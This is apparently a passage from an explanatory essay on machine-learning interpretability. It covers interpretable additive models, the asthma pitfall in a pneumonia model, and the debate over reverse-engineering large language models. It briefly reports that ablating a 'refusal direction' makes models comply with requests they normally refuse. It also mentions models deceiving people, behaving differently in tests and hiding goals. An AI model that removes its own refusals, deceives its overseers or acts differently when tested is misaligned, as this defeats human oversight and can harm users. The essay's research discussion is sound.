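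They understood very little of how the model worked, but they learned that the original result was misleading. The 8 per cent figure is less certain. The subtraction only partly removed the problem and, as Google DeepMind warns, it is hard to tell whether such a change exposes behaviour the tests had missed or causes new behaviour.

### Predicting a class of behaviour

Nobody can explain a model's refusals of harmful requests one request at a time, but it may be enough to find something the refusals have in common and use it to predict new cases. For example, if a single direction in the activations is responsible for refusals, removing it should make the model comply with requests it normally refuses. Researchers have found that removing such a direction has this effect in a number of models.

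Researchers at Google DeepMind expected classifiers built from a few sparse autoencoder entries to work better than ordinary classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of input, but the classifiers mostly didn't. The researchers say they learned far more from tests like this than from improving their reconstruction scores.

Explanations can also fail on new data. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott describe a 2021 study of the language model BERT in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In one dataset, the sentences that most strongly activated a particular unit shared a clear pattern, but in another, the same unit responded most strongly to quite different sentences. A prediction about a class of behaviour can therefore be relied on only for the range of inputs it has been tested on. Rare combinations outside that range can stay unexplained if occasional mistakes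 are tolerable.

### Ruling out a rare disaster

If a single failure would be catastrophic, rare combinations of features matter most, because an explanation that is right for 99.9 per cent of inputs may leave out the one that causes the disaster.

A commenter on *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, an essay by one of the OpenAI researchers behind the weight-sparse models, argues that being certain of the answer to even one question about a model requires knowing the model in full detail, because a person has to show that no hidden structure anywhere in it would overturn the answer. Neel Nanda, who led the study of the network that adds on a circle and now heads a team at Google DeepMind, also sees no realistic way to get such guarantees for large models, according to quotations in *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*.

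The commenter's argument holds for a person working alone, but it doesn't cover software. A verification tool can account for every detail of the loan network and return a proof that nobody has to read. This can't be done for large language models because they are too big and because it is hard to state precisely which outputs would be disastrous.

It is often easier to limit what the model's output can cause. If the bank's payment software never pays out more than 50,000 on one loan, the bank can't lose more than that on a single decision, whatever the inputs, and nobody has to explain the model to know this. Such a limit is much harder to write for a model that produces text or code, because harmful outputs don't share a simple property like exceeding a set amount.

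### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that the need for a separate explanation is usually avoidable. A simple imitation that agrees with the original model 90 per cent of the time misrepresents it in one case in ten, and an imitation that always agreed would make the original unnecessary. Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, because many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well and there is a good chance that one of them is simple.

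One of her examples is a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information. A defendant can see that the rules use age and sex and can object to that, although being readable doesn't make the rules fair.

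Additive models can represent more than a few rules and still be readable. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) describes a version that resembles an ANOVA decomposition with only the constant, the single effects and a few chosen pair effects. Each single effect is drawn as a curve, and each pair effect as a map with one variable along each side and colours for the values. Software fits the curves first, then ranks the pairs by how much each would reduce the remaining error and keeps the best. The pictures are a complete explanation because anyone can calculate the model's exact score for any input by reading one value from each picture and adding them up.

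The bank's three-sentence rule fits this form. Let r be 0.2 for people with less than six months in their jobs and 0.4 for everyone else. The bank approves an applicant if

r × income − debt

is above zero. For Ben, this is 0.2 × 40,000 − 12,000 = −4,000, and for Anna it is 0.4 × 40,000 − 18,000 = −2,000. Income and job need a map because r depends on the job, while debt needs only a curve. The analyst has eleven pictures to read, ten curves and one map, and seven of the curves are flat. Those flat curves supply the assurance that no other variable matters, which a verification tool would have to prove for the network.

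At a hundred values per variable, the eleven pictures contain 11,000 numbers, over three times as many as the network has parameters. The pictures are still easier to understand than the network because each number has its own meaning. Including a map for each of the 45 pairs of variables would bring the total to 55 pictures. With a hundred variables, a curve for each variable and a map for each pair would make 5,050 pictures, while a hundred curves and only twenty maps would make 120.

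In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues compared such models with less readable ones on two hospital datasets. Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a random patient who died, or who had to return to hospital, above a random one who did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Death from pneumonia (46 variables) | Return to hospital (3,956 variables) |
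|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive, curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive, with some pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairwise interactions matched or beat the less readable models on two hospital datasets. This refutes the idea that accuracy always requires an unreadable model, though the additive model's inventors ran the comparison and two hospital datasets don't represent all tabular data. Reading the whole model becomes impractical on the second dataset, where 3,956 curves would take 66 hours at one minute each. A doctor would realistically look only at the curves that affect a particular patient.

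Reading the pneumonia model revealed that it gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. Accuracy scores can't reveal this problem, since the pattern makes the predictions more accurate, but a doctor who reads the curve can object to the pattern and have it removed.

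There is no equivalent for open-ended language so far. For GPT-2's inputs, the curves would need a value for each of 50,257 tokens at each of 1,024 positions, or about 51 million values. The maps for all pairs of positions would need about 1.3 × 10^15 values. Even together, the curves and maps would miss most of what matters, because the effect of the hundredth word in a text depends on far more than one other word. The weight-sparse models are an attempt at something similar, but Google DeepMind sees no sign that such techniques will become efficient enough for the most capable models.

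### The dispute over large models

People who want to understand the most capable language models have to study models that nobody designed to be interpretable. They disagree about how ambitious this work should be.

Amodei wants a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, which he compares to a medical MRI scan. His main reason is that a model might deceive people, which would make observing its behaviour unreliable. In 2025, he said he would bet strongly that researchers would develop such a method within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Anthropic had found over 30 million internal features in a medium-sized model, but he suspects that even a small model has a billion or more, so the share found would be at most about 3 per cent. He says partial progress is still useful because each advance helps people find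 more problems.

Hendrycks and Hiscott think that trying to explain a model through its individual parts starts at the wrong level. They point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that individual parts reveal little. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing molecules, and a driver often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next. A large model takes up terabytes, so an explanation that fits into a paragraph would have to be about a billion times shorter. If that were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably have been much simpler. Compression also tends to lose the unusual cases, where risks often arise. They recommend studying patterns across many units, as in representation engineering, which finds patterns associated with a property such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens them.

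The argument from size works against a single short explanation of everything a model does, but it is weaker against a large library of explanations that people consult one at a time. The objection about unusual cases also applies to the critics' own method, because a single pattern for honesty is an extreme compression of how a model behaves.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also say the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes this with several examples. In 2013, for instance, researchers used a new method for studying image classifiers to build the best one of its time. More recent discoveries about language models led to better designs. These examples show that interpretability has helped people build better models, which is a different goal from making them safe.

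Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, summarised Nanda's view as being that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. The team says that progress was disappointing and that approximations of activations still have large errors that show no sign of going away. Also, when researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment doesn't show what the first part normally does. The team now picks a practical problem, such as stopping a model from behaving differently in tests, and tries the simplest methods first. It doesn't say others should stop trying to understand whole networks, but it thinks their work should be judged by how much it helps with such problems.

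*An ambitious vision for interpretability*, the OpenAI researcher's reply, compares complete understanding to a debugger, which lets programmers watch their code run step by step. Programmers without one add print statements and guess, and they may not realise how many of their assumptions are wrong. The essay argues that a fix is more likely to keep working in future models if people know why it works. It proposes measuring progress with tests such as replacing a model's activations with ones calculated from the explanations, then checking whether the model still performs well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, which the essay treats as room for improvement, though it concedes that full understanding might be impossible.

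None of these researchers thinks that anyone fully understands a large model today, and even Amodei's scan would be a diagnostic test rather than a complete explanation. They disagree about whether detailed knowledge of mechanisms will support reliable claims about untested situations, and whether it will do so soon enough to justify the effort. Scores on practical tasks can't easily settle this, because the tasks cover only situations that somebody has thought to test. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that judging research by such scores crowds out understanding. The partial answer from Nanda's team is that tasks can test understanding directly, for example by asking researchers to uncover a goal hidden in a model.

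Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued that networks look opaque mainly because of bad tools and a lack of imagination. For example, one unit in an image model responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken this as a sign that unrelated things share a unit, but Cammarata thinks the unit detects pointed objects. It also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a snail's shell. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

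The increase is striking, but part of it may come from accepting broader labels, and a unit's main meaning needn't cover everything it does. Nanda replied that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. A unit for pointed objects might do something harmful only when a unit for socks is also active. Even a perfect label for every unit in GPT-2 XL would leave the joint effects of about 47 billion pairs of units to explain.

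### Explaining the training instead of the result

In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording observe that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of parameters. They suggest that people should understand such a network through its architecture, training objective and learning rule instead of its trained parameters. Amodei similarly compares today's developers to gardeners, who choose the conditions in which a plant grows but can't predict its exact shape.

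The network that adds on a circle is a good test of this proposal, because researchers know both how it learned and what it learned. Someone who knew that training included weight decay could reasonably have expected the network to drop its memorised answers once it had a general method. But they could not have predicted which five frequencies it would use. They would also have struggled to predict which designs lead to the circle algorithm and which to the pizza algorithm.

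From the learning rule, the bank can predict that the loan model will perform well on typical applicants and give unreliable scores for combinations of applicant details that never occurred in training. It can't tell from the rule whether the model relies on income or on a closely correlated variable such as tax. To predict the model's decision on Ben from the rule, the bank would have to rerun the training, which would reproduce the model.

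The proposal is more useful for explaining why a model has a particular fault. A doctor can see from the pneumonia model's curve that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but can't learn the reason by studying the model, because it lies in how hospitals treated the patients in the training data.
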